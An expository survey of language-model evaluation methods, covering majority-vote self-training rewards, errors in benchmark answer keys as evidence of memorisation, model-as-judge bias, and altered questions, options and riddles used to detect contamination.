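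Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, uses the history of the votes to adjust training. It shrinks the reward while a question's most common answer keeps changing, and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips many updates on questions that were once contested but have since settled. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, it cut the share of questions that declined, including milder declines, from 60.2% to 28.0%, and the model scored 57.3%, compared with 52.1% under ordinary voting. Lin and colleagues say it works best when a model starts with 30–70% of its samples correct.

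### Checking the label with a tool

A program that calculates the answer can provide the outside information that a vote lacks. In Liao and colleagues' method, a second language model reads each solution and writes a short Python program to work out the answer. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes, typically five instead of one.

Suppose that in the first ten-sample round above, two of the three correct solutions pass the check and none of the wrong ones do. The correct answer then gets 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 votes and beats the most common wrong answer, which has 4. If the check also wrongly passes two of the four solutions with that wrong answer, the wrong answer gets 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12 votes and wins again.

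The method beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the score rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The difference was larger on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The untrained model scored 52.1% on these puzzles. Training on votes lowered the score to 48.6%, and adding a logic solver to check the answers raised it to 78.5%.

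The checking model has to be good enough to write a program that actually tests the answer. A very small checking model often wrote programs that just printed the proposed answer. With that checker, a model scored 32.0% on MATH-500, below the 34.6% from plain voting. The method also needs questions whose answers a program can check.

### Rewording the question

*Self-Harmony* (2025) looks for answers that survive when the question is reworded. If p₀ and p₁ are an answer's shares of the samples for the original and reworded questions, its score is the harmonic mean

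2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁).

Suppose a wrong answer makes up 60% of the samples for the original question and 10% for the reworded one, while the correct answer makes up 30% and 40%. Pooling the samples gives a tie, since both average 35%. The harmonic mean penalises an answer that depends on one wording, so it is 17% for the wrong answer and 34% for the correct one. In four reported comparisons, selecting the answer with the highest harmonic mean gave the right label more often than majority voting, by 3 to 14 percentage points.

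The rule cannot reject a wrong answer that the model gives equally often under both wordings. Shen and colleagues make this objection to several methods that rely on the model's own answers or self-assessments, because the same mistake can affect every signal.

### A trained corrector

Shen and colleagues instead trained a separate corrector model to judge solutions, using questions with known answers. They gave extra weight to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers, where popularity is misleading. During the main training, the corrector checks the most common answer and, if it rejects that, the second most common. If it rejects both, no sample gets a reward.

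On one set of responses, training the corrector raised the accuracy of its judgements from 71.9% to 86.5% and cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 52.1% to 18.4%. On 92,160 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, majority voting gave 5,100 wrong rewards and the corrector gave 3,365. The corrector rewarded far fewer wrong answers than voting did, but withheld the reward from more correct ones.

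Final scores were higher than with plain voting in all nine combinations tested. Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.4% on a set of AMC problems, compared with 56.1% under plain voting, and 24.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.2%. Training on the true answers gave 24.7% on AIME 2024. However, the method needs labelled questions. For MATH-500, Shen and colleagues set aside 130 of the 500 to develop the corrector.

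### Reading a rise in agreement

Majority-vote training gives a reward of 1 to each sample with the most common answer and 0 to the rest, so a question's average reward equals its agreement rate. Rising agreement therefore shows that the optimiser is working, but not whether the model is settling on correct or wrong answers. A falling flip rate doesn't show this either, only that the most common answers are changing less often.

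Agreement also becomes less useful for judging individual answers. In the earlier example, the model's modal answer was right on 70% of questions, and a unanimous answer was right 82% of the time. If training made the samples unanimous on nearly every question without changing any modal answer, a unanimous answer would be right only about 70% of the time. A calibration of the agreement rate done before such training would therefore no longer be accurate.

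Accuracy often rises with agreement, as it did on most of the mathematics benchmarks. Confirming this requires questions with trustworthy answers, and an average score can hide questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong. Scoring each question before and after training would reveal those losses, and counting the questions with at least one correct sample would show whether the model still sometimes produces the right answers.

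## Checking whether the answer key is right

Benchmark answer keys often contain mistakes, which make scores less accurate but also help a tester tell solving from memorising. A model that works out the answer and a model that has memorised the key give the same answer when the key is right. When the key is wrong, the model that memorised it repeats the mistake and is marked correct, while the model that solved the problem is marked wrong for giving the right answer.

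Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 950, and a model that has memorised the key scores 1,000. A score of 970 needs explaining, because the model must have given the key's wrong answer at least 20 times.

A score below 950 doesn't rule out memorisation. Suppose each question has four options, and a model has memorised 30% of the key and solves 90% of the other questions. It scores about 900 and gives the key's wrong answer on about 16 of the 50 questions where the key is wrong. A model that scores 900 without memorising anything would do so on about one, if its errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. So the answers to those 50 questions are better evidence of whether a model memorised the key than its total score.

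### Why a model might repeat the key's mistake

A model can match a wrong key without having seen it. If the person who wrote the key believed a popular myth, and the model learned the same myth from the web, both will give the same wrong answer. The question may also have a tempting wrong option that they both chose. Or the key may have been right, and the person who "corrected" it made the mistake.

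How strongly a match with a wrong key suggests memorisation therefore depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose someone typed C in the key when they meant B. Reasoning wouldn't lead anyone to C, so a solver that gets 5% of questions wrong would choose it less than 2% of the time, whereas a memoriser would choose it almost every time. A match multiplies the odds of memorisation by about 60. If the mistake comes from a misconception that misleads solvers half the time, a match only doubles the odds. Testers should check what kind of mistake each wrong key contains before they count matches.

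The tester also has to find the wrong keys. An obvious place to look is among questions where several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, such as the GPQA question in Ding's data where four models answered D and the key listed B. But a search limited to such questions misses the wrong keys that models repeat, which are the ones that could reveal memorisation.

### A corrected key for word meanings

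*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) corrected a benchmark in which a system reads a word in a sentence and picks its meaning from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. In one sentence, companies buy stakes in "auctioned fields". The old key defined "field" as a piece of land cleared of trees, but the sentence is about oil fields.

Other researchers had already corrected this key in 2022, leaving 4,917 questions. Checking all of them by hand would have cost too much, so Philippov and colleagues limited the review to the 363 questions on which at least six of eight variants of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, disagreed with the key.

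Three professional lexicographers then reviewed these questions separately. They saw the sentence and all the dictionary meanings, but not the old label or any model's choice, and they could say that no meaning fitted. The new key used whichever meaning at least two of them chose. This changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. The other 56 questions were removed from the benchmark, 27 because at least two reviewers could not answer and 29 because no two agreed.

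Philippov and colleagues scored the same stored answers against both keys. ConSeC and BEM in the table are older systems built specifically for this task.

| System | Marks gained with the new key | Marks lost | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 190 | 5 | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 177 | 17 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| ConSeC | 113 | 79 | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| BEM | 95 | 79 | 79.3% | 79.7% |

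All the gains and losses come from the 211 changed questions. A model that had memorised the published key should have lost marks on them, because it would have kept giving the old answers. GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost 5. It cannot have memorised the new labels, because they did not exist when OpenAI trained it. Philippov and colleagues call this "evidence, not proof", and add that it bears on whether the model memorised the published labels, not on whether it memorised correct usage from other texts.

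GPT-5.5's small number of losses is weak evidence because the way questions were selected for review almost guaranteed it. A question was reviewed only if most of the GPT-5.5 variants disputed the old label, so any wrong label that the variants agreed with stayed in the key. The gains are more informative because the lexicographers could have backed the old label or chosen a third meaning. GPT-5.5 agreed with the lexicographers on 66% of the 307 questions that they reviewed and kept.

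Claude Fable 5 provides a better test because Anthropic released it after the selection. It gave the old label on only 17 of the 211 questions. A second Claude model answered 18 of the 211 because Fable 5's safety filter had blocked them, but excluding those barely changes the result. Even so, the selection probably lowered this number too, because the models tend to give answers that differ from the same labels. Philippov and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the 307 questions, kappa averaged 0.79 between models, 0.60 between lexicographers and 0.55 between a model and a lexicographer. The researchers interpret the high agreement between models as a sign of shared biases, not evidence that the models were right.

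One question, on the meaning of "negotiation" in "180-page negotiation text", shows how a shared bias can look like memorisation. The old key's answer was a discussion aimed at an agreement, and three leading models chose the same meaning. All three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating. The models may have memorised the old label, or a shared bias may have led them to the same reading. We can't tell which from their answers alone.

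The models could also have influenced the new labels. The review tool highlighted meanings that the earlier annotation or the automatic systems had marked as plausible, without showing which source each came from. The instructions told reviewers that a highlight was not a hint, but Philippov and colleagues did not measure whether the highlights affected the reviewers' choices.

The remaining 4,554 questions kept their old labels without human review. As a rough check, Philippov and colleagues counted the labels that five other model families all disputed, and found 16. This check cannot find a wrong label that the models repeat, so it is weak evidence about memorisation. The researchers plan to have lexicographers review a random sample, which could find such labels.

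Some of the changed labels are also debatable. All three lexicographers agreed on only 35.5% of the 363 questions, though this rose to 63.1% when Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings. For the memorisation test, a tester should use the questions where the reviewers were unanimous and the old label was clearly wrong, as in the oil fields example.

### When the best models repeat the mistakes

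In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. An algorithm flagged suspicious items, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged item that was checked. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors among the 50,000 labelled photographs in the ImageNet set.

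Northcutt and colleagues then ranked 34 models on only the ImageNet photographs for which the workers had agreed on a different label. The models that did best on the old labels did worst on the corrected ones. NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Over the whole test set, correcting the errors barely changed the ranking.

These models had not trained on the test photographs. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models were better at learning the systematic mistakes in the training labels, and that designers had chosen the newer models partly for their scores on the faulty test labels. Either could make a model repeat wrong answers from a key it had never seen. ConSeC and BEM may be a similar case. They repeated the old label on 79 of the 211 word-meaning questions whose labels had changed, and their scores on two other versions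 of the test rose by several points after Philippov and colleagues retrained them on relabelled text.

The size of the ranking change is less certain. For ImageNet, the algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions, and the comparison included only items for which the workers accepted the algorithm's proposed label. This may have favoured ResNet-18, a closely related model.

Northcutt and colleagues also tested how much their algorithm had missed. Experts reviewed about 1,000 flagged ImageNet photographs and 1,000 unflagged ones. They found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones, which raised the estimated share of problem labels in the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%. Most of the unflagged photographs with problems fitted two labels, and only 3.2% of all the unflagged photographs had a clearly better label. A tester who wants to catch a model that has memorised the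 answers needs those clear cases, and many of them can be among the unflagged items because most items are unflagged.

### The FrontierMath correction

Benchmarks written and checked by experts can also contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 problems in the set. A secondary source, systems-analysis.ru, reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

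If none of those 147 problems had a usable key, a perfect solver could have scored at most 58% on the old version. The real limit was probably higher, because some corrections changed a problem's wording and may not have changed its answer. A tester who knew which answers had changed could look for models that still gave the old ones.

*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the correction and rankings stayed broadly similar. Scores would rise if models had been solving problems but losing marks to a faulty key. But removing impossible problems also raises scores, so comparing the same problems marked under both keys would give stronger evidence.

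### Keys made by majority vote

For some questions, the majority decides which answer is correct. On a test of emotional intelligence, people may have to judge how much anger a face expresses or what would calm a quarrel. Often no independent fact settles the answer, so the test's designers build the key from the answers of a large group of people. In one version, the group's most common answer gets full marks and the others get nothing. In another, the score for each answer is the proportion of the group that chose it. The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test uses the second version, and the group can be either the general public or a panel of emotion researchers.

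Suppose 60% of the group chose A, 25% chose B, 10% chose C and 5% chose D. Under the second method, A earns 0.60 marks and B earns 0.25. A randomly chosen member of the group earns on average 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.1² + 0.05², or about 0.44. The group's most common answer always earns the highest possible score, however the model arrived at it. Someone who answers B earns 0.35 marks less than someone who answers A, even if B is correct.

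Using the majority's answer as the key also rewards uniformity. In Park and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 always chose the kiss over the $50, while only a narrow majority of people did. If the kiss were the correct answer, every GPT-3.5 run would count as right and nearly half the people would count as wrong, although neither choice is a mistake.

The wrong-key test doesn't work here, because an answer is correct only in the sense that the group preferred it. A high score does show that the model's answers match what people like those in the group usually say. Models don't always match people, because the default they share may differ from the human one, as it often did in Parikh's census. But even a perfect score can't show that a model understands emotions better than the people whose answers made the key. The same limit applies when the key comes from a majority of experts instead of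 the public.

The corrected word-meaning key is also a majority vote, by two of three lexicographers. But readers can check this vote against the sentence and the dictionary definitions, and the lexicographers' written reasons are public.

### A model's answers as the key

Testers sometimes have no key and use another model's answers instead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this on the HELM leaderboard by treating the most accurate model from each company as a judge and marking the other models against its answers. The judges scored less accurate models too high, especially those from the judge's own company, and scored more accurate models too low.

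The table uses invented numbers for a judge that is right on 80 of 100 questions.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 76 |
| Only the judge right | 25 | 4 |
| Only the model right | 5 | 14 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 4 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 2 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 80 |

The judge counts an answer as correct whenever it matches its own, so

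inflation = (both wrong, same answer) − (only the model right).

The weaker model gains 9 marks for mistakes it shares with the judge and loses 5 for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong. The stronger model gains 4 and loses 14, so the judge shrinks a real gap of 30 points to 16. If the weaker model had shared only 5 wrong answers with the judge, as expected by chance with four options, its score would have been accurate.

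The judge's mistakes have the same effect as errors in the answer key. A model that makes the same mistakes gains marks for wrong answers, as a model that had memorised the key would, even if it has memorised nothing.

### Judges that have a reference answer

A judge has an easier job if it has the correct answer and only needs to decide whether a reply means the same thing. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses judges this way in a test where models answer questions about images in their own words. Eleven openly available models each compared the final reply with a human-written reference answer, and the majority decided whether the two matched.

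To check the panel, two people graded 400 conversations without seeing its votes. They agreed on 97.5% and settled the rest by discussion. The panel matched their verdict on 96.0% of the conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. All eleven judges agreed on 27.8% of the conversations, and they matched the human verdict on 99.1% of those. When the judges split, the majority matched it 94.8% of the time.

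With a single judge, the results would have depended heavily on which model was chosen. The most lenient judge passed 72% of the replies and the strictest passed 40%. After adjusting for the model's ability and the judge's leniency, Sai Teja and colleagues also found that every judge favoured its own replies, by 2.6 percentage points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. In the panel, each model has only one of the eleven votes on its own replies.

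The 96% shows that the panel can compare a reply with a reference answer, but not that the reference answers are right, because the two human graders used the same ones. If a reference answer were wrong, the panel and the human graders could agree perfectly and both mark a correct reply as wrong. As a separate safeguard, a second person checked each answer in this benchmark when it was written.

### How much people need to check

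To use errors in the answer key as a test for memorisation, people have to work out the answers without seeing the key or any model's answer. They should check a random sample as well as the questions where models' answers differ from the key. If 5% of the key is wrong, a random sample of 200 questions will contain about ten errors. That is enough to catch a model that has memorised the whole key, provided the errors are arbitrary. If the model has memorised only a tenth of the key, there is a 35% chance that it has memorised none of the ten errors. With 50 errors, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

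When a judge supplies its own answers, people need to check those answers as well as the marks it gives. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each pair of judge and model against answers known to be right. The inflation in a model's marks depends on the mistakes it shares with the judge, so a correction worked out for one model may be wrong for another.

When a judge has a reference answer, people have to check both that answer and a sample of the judge's decisions. The sample has to be large enough for each model, not just for the panel as a whole. Sai Teja and colleagues checked 400 conversations, about 36 from each of the eleven models. If the panel disagrees with people on 4% of a model's conversations, a sample of 36 gives an estimate of how much the panel inflates that model's score, with a margin of about 6.5 points either way. With 400 conversations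 per model, the margin would be about 2 points.

When an answer key is made from a group's majority answers, the main things to check are who was in the group and whether the questions have factual answers that the majority could have missed. If they do, an expert can look for questions the majority got wrong, and the tester can use those like any other questions with wrong keys.

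## Changing the question or its options so that a different answer becomes right

When an answer key contains a mistake, solving the problem and memorising the key lead to different answers. Testers can create the same conflict by changing a question or its options so that a different answer becomes right. A model that works out its answers should switch to the new one, while a model that relies on memory or a shared default tends to keep its old answer.

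Some of these changes take more work than others. A program can rearrange the options of a whole benchmark in seconds and replace the right option almost as easily. Withholding the options requires a way to grade free-form answers, and altering the question requires someone to write the new version and check its answer.

### Counting the misses that repeat the old answer

Suppose a model correctly answers 180 of 200 four-option questions. A tester then changes every question so that a different option becomes right, and the model answers only 120 correctly. Its score may have fallen from 90% to 60% because it was relying on the old answers or because the altered questions are harder, and the scores alone don't show which.

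Each altered question has three wrong options, one of which is the old answer. If the model were only struggling with harder questions, and its 80 misses were spread evenly over the wrong options, about 27 would be the old answer. Chance would rarely move that number by more than eight or nine. If 60 of the misses repeat the old answer, something is making the model favor it. Let x be the number of misses that come from sticking to the old answer, with the rest spread evenly. Then x + (80 − x)/3 = 60, which gives x = 50.

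Another model's score could fall by the same amount with only 27 of its wrong answers matching the old ones. Harder questions would then be the more likely explanation. A third model could miss just 20 questions and give the old answer on all of them. Its score would barely fall, but nearly all its errors would come from sticking to the old answer.

A tester can also compare the model's new answers with its earlier ones, whether or not those were right. If the model answered D where the original key listed A, and it still answers D after the change, a memorised key can't be the reason, though a default preference for D could be. It also helps to sample each altered question many times. A model that gave A in 48 of 50 samples before the change and in 45 of 50 afterwards is clearly stuck on its old answer. If its answers scatter instead, the change may have disrupted its recall, or the new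 question may be too hard for it.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption of an even spread, because the old answer may be the most tempting wrong option even for someone who has never seen the original question. New questions can provide a better baseline (see the last part of this section).

### Rearranging the options

The simplest change is to assign the same options to different letters. Ding tried this on 48 GPQA questions, twelve with the right answer at each letter, sampling each question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer was right on 50% of the questions in the original order and on 29% after shuffling. GPT-4.1 fell less, from 46% to 39%. Ding calls these drops suggestive because, with so few questions, the margins of error overlap.

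Mini's most common answer had the same content in every order of the options on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. So mini can't have been right in every order on more than 35% of the questions, although it scored 50% in the original order.

Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, whichever option was placed there. This bias probably explains little of the fall in mini's score. Avoiding D lowers the score when D is right and raises it when D is wrong, so with right answers spread evenly over the letters, the total should be about the same in any order. The fall may be partly chance, or mini's answers may have depended on something about the original arrangement, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

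Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied letter preferences across 24 models and 500 MMLU questions. Ali tested whether some questions form groups, so that a model that gets one right tends to get the others right too, more often than its overall ability would predict. Such a group might depend on knowledge that some models lack. The strongest pattern followed the letter of the right answer.

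To check this, Ali moved every option one, two or three letters along, so that a right answer at B might move to C. A question whose answer moved to C then behaved like the questions that had their answers at C before. If the pattern came from knowledge, each question would have kept its place in the pattern. The correlation with the letter was 0.60 to 0.64, and the correlation with the question's own earlier place in the pattern was −0.06 to 0.16.

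Much of this effect came from one model. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, answered A 81% of the time when the options were in their original order, and it did worse than blind guessing when the right answer was at any other letter. Ali measured the pattern's strength with an eigenvalue of the correlations between questions, which was 49.9 for all 24 models. Without Llama-3.2-1B it dropped to 35.0, a value that differences in ability and some guessing could produce. Removing any other single model left it between 47.1 and 52.4. A weaker grouping by letter remained among the other 23 models, but some, such as Gemma-2-9B, were about equally accurate at every letter. Testers therefore have to check each model for a letter preference rather than infer one from a group result.

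Ali also scored the models by a stricter rule, which counts a question as correct only if the model is right in all four rotations. A model that always answers A never passes, and one that guesses at random passes one question in 256 instead of one in four. The rule also penalizes models that are merely unreliable. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right in each rotation passes all four only 66% of the time. Sampling several answers in each rotation and taking the most common one would reduce this penalty.

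A model that has memorised the words of the right option, or favours them by default, still passes, as it does with the swapped options on the fallacy item.

### Replacing the right option

To detect a model that remembers only the wording of the right answer, the tester has to remove that wording. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which then became the right answer. On the fallacy item from MMLU, this change would remove "appeal to ignorance", so a model that only remembers that phrase would have no option to match. To answer correctly, the model would have to reject "double negative", "equivocation" and "burden of proof".

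Sánchez Salido and colleagues made this change to 13,346 MMLU questions and to 950 questions from UNED-Access 2024, a set of Spanish university-entrance questions that has never been public. They tested models on both sets in English and Spanish. The table shows the share of right answers in each set's original language for some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, option replaced | Private exam, original | Private exam, option replaced |
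|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 84% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 77% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |

On average, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues read the larger loss on MMLU, whose questions are public, as a sign of contamination. It may be, although the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty. But the models lost half their accuracy even on questions that none of them should have seen, so memorised items explain little of the loss.

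Their second sign of contamination is weaker still. They report that models lose more on questions in the original language, which are more likely to be in the training data than translations, but their averages show slightly larger losses on the translations. On MMLU, written in English, the average loss was 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the private exam, written in Spanish, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

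GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weakest models, was right on 9% of the changed MMLU questions, where blind guessing would give about 25%. Ignorance alone can't explain a score that far below chance, so the model must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the others". Exam writers often include this option, but it is rarely the right answer, and a model can learn this from its training data. In this test it is always right, so a model's score is the rate at which it picks that option, and a model that always picked it would score 100% without reading the question.

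Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, replaced one option in four-option questions with "No other option is correct". The phrase replaced the right answer a quarter of the time and a wrong one the rest of the time, so a tester can check whether a model favors the phrase even when it is wrong. DeepSeek-R1-70B picked it 58% of the time when it was right and 6% when it was wrong, so it wasn't drawn to the phrase in general, but it still chose a wrong answer in the other 42% of cases where the phrase was right. Qwen2.5-72B picked the phrase 48% of the time when it was right and 43% when it was wrong, so its choice depended little on whether the phrase was right.

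Raman and colleagues say that most reasoning models followed the DeepSeek pattern. QwQ-32B was an exception, with 36% and 37%. Models can also choose the phrase too often. When Raman and colleagues hid the question and showed only the options, reasoning models picked it 56% of the time, often because their reasoning treated the question as a trick. A low or high score on the simpler test may therefore reflect a model's assumptions about exams.

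### Reasoning before the options appear

Options can also help a model that has neither memorised the answer nor solved the problem. When asked to solve an equation, the model can substitute each option and check which one fits. It may also rule out options that look like typical wrong answers. Raman and colleagues measured how much models gain this way by varying what they showed 27 models on 15 benchmarks.

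| Format | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Question and options together | Reasons with the options in view, then picks one |
| Question only | Reasons and writes its own answer |
| Question first, options later | Reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and picks one |
| Options only | Picks an option without seeing the question |
| A "no other option" choice | Picks from a set in which that phrase has replaced one option |

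Hiding the options removes the information they carry without changing the right answer. If 48 of 50 samples agree on B when the options are visible, but the model's answers scatter when they are hidden, the options produced the agreement. If most of the answers given without options still match the value listed as B, the options did not produce the agreement.

All the models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to write their own answer. Some gain is bound to occur, because a model that can't solve a question may still guess right. Raman and colleagues therefore subtract the effect of guessing:

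excess = (accuracy with options − 1/k) − (accuracy without options) × (k − 1)/k,

where k is the number of options. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.3% without options. With four options and blind guesses on everything it couldn't solve, it would have reached about 83%, and only accuracy above that level would count as excess. Nearly every model had some.

Another innocent explanation is that a model makes a small error, finds no option equal to its result, and picks the nearest one. This happened in only about 23% of the questions that a reasoning model got right with options and wrong without them. The share was much higher for some other models, up to 86% for Gemma-3-12B.

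Models could work out some answers from the options alone. Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above guessing without seeing any question. More options didn't reliably prevent this, as reasoning models beat guessing by a wider margin with the ten options in MMLU-Pro than other models did with the four in MMLU.

Showing the options only after the model has reasoned is meant to keep the convenience of a letter answer without letting the options help the model reason. This format works best with models that can then give a letter straight away. A reasoning model will start to reason again when the options appear, unless the tester can turn its reasoning off for the second step. Raman and colleagues turned it off for the Qwen3 models, which gained more from seeing the options while they reasoned than any of the non-reasoning models did.

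The gap between multiple-choice and free-answer scores isn't all due to test-gaming. Options show what form the answer should take and how precise it should be, and the program that marks free answers can reject a correct answer because of its form. Checking each option against the question can also be sound reasoning, even if it is easier than finding the answer without options. The gap shows how far a multiple-choice score overstates what the model can do without them.

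Raman and colleagues had to drop questions that can't be answered without their options, such as "Which of the following...". This cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. Removing the options also can't expose contamination by itself, because a model that has memorised the words of an answer can still write them.

### Altered riddles

Changing the question is the most direct test, because the model can still recall the original answer but that answer is now wrong. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick no longer applied. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that a night has passed.

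Nine models each answered all 60 items ten times, at temperature 1 and without extended reasoning. A hundred people answered six items each, three of each kind. Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model had memorized the original riddles by giving it the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue word for word. The last column of the table shows how many riddles each model completed almost exactly.

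| | Right on originals | Right on altered versions | Originals recalled almost exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

The models did much better on the original riddles, while people did much better on the altered versions. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the nine models on the originals but last on the altered versions.

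When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. Better general ability would raise both, so these opposite effects are good evidence that remembered answers interfered with solving the altered riddles.

The effect is modest, though. Multiplying the odds by 0.76 lowers a 50% chance to 43%, while the models' average fell by 34 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recalled the same number of riddles almost exactly, yet Gemini still answered 86% of the altered ones correctly. So a model can memorize the original riddle and still handle the new version correctly.

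On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick or a hidden meaning. This figure doesn't show how often the models gave the old answer, since a model looking for a trick can also invent a new one. Much of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from a broader, shared habit of treating anything that sounds like a riddle as a riddle.

Some altered riddles can be read in more than one way. For example, the horse could still be called Sunday and leave on a Monday. Fascendini and colleagues found such cases while marking the replies and accepted any alternative answer that made logical sense. The percentages above count those answers as correct, and the models also did worse on the altered riddles when only the intended answer counted.

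People got about a fifth of the altered riddles wrong, so a perfect score is too much to expect of a model. But they looked for a trick in only 11.6% of their answers to these riddles, compared with 49.7% for the models. This shows that most of the altered riddles are clear enough to readers who don't already know the riddle. It doesn't show that people would resist a remembered answer, because Fascendini and colleagues left out responses from people who already knew the riddle. A fairer comparison of how people and models handle remembered answers would recruit people who know the originals well.

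### Altered mathematics problems

Mathematics makes it easier to change an answer and check the new one. In *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. The simple version, usually made by changing some numbers, had a different answer but the same method of solution. The hard version changed the problem so that the old method no longer worked. A second annotator checked every new answer.

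| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The simple edits act as a control for difficulty. If a model had stored only the answers, its score would collapse when the numbers changed, even though the new problems are about as hard as the old ones. o1-mini's score didn't change, but MetaMath-13B, an open model built for mathematics, lost about two-thirds of its score. The loss came entirely from problems in the part of MATH that developers may use for training, where its score fell from 32.3% to 7.3%. On problems from the part reserved for testing, its score rose from 5.2% to 7.8%.

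The drops in accuracy after the hard edits are more ambiguous, because the annotators made those problems harder. Huang and colleagues therefore read the models' wrong solutions. In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter then has to be in the middle, so the answer becomes 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. In 20 repeated attempts, it was right half the time, and 30% of its errors were of this kind.

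Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and estimate that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's failures on the hard edits and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With a sample that small, the share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. They also define memorisation broadly, to include applying a familiar method where it no longer fits. That is a different fault from reciting an answer, and a model can make it on a problem it has never seen.

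Checking altered problems by hand is slow. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program that hides one number in a problem, supplies the original answer as a fact, and asks for the hidden number. In the GSM8K problem about Henry's 60-mile bike trip, the answer was the 25 miles between his stops. The reversed problem would give the 25 miles and ask for the length of the whole trip. The new answer, 60, is known from the start. Google's Gemini 3 Flash writes the new text and then solves the problem as a check.

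Open-weight models did worse on these reversed problems in some cases and better in others. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 model fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on the 2024 AIME problems, while Google's Gemma3-12B rose from 14.3% to 46.4% on the 2025 problems. Zhao and colleagues attribute some of the gains to low starting scores and small benchmarks. The check may also contribute to the gains, because it discards any reversed problem that Gemini 3 Flash fails to solve, which removes some of the hardest problems.

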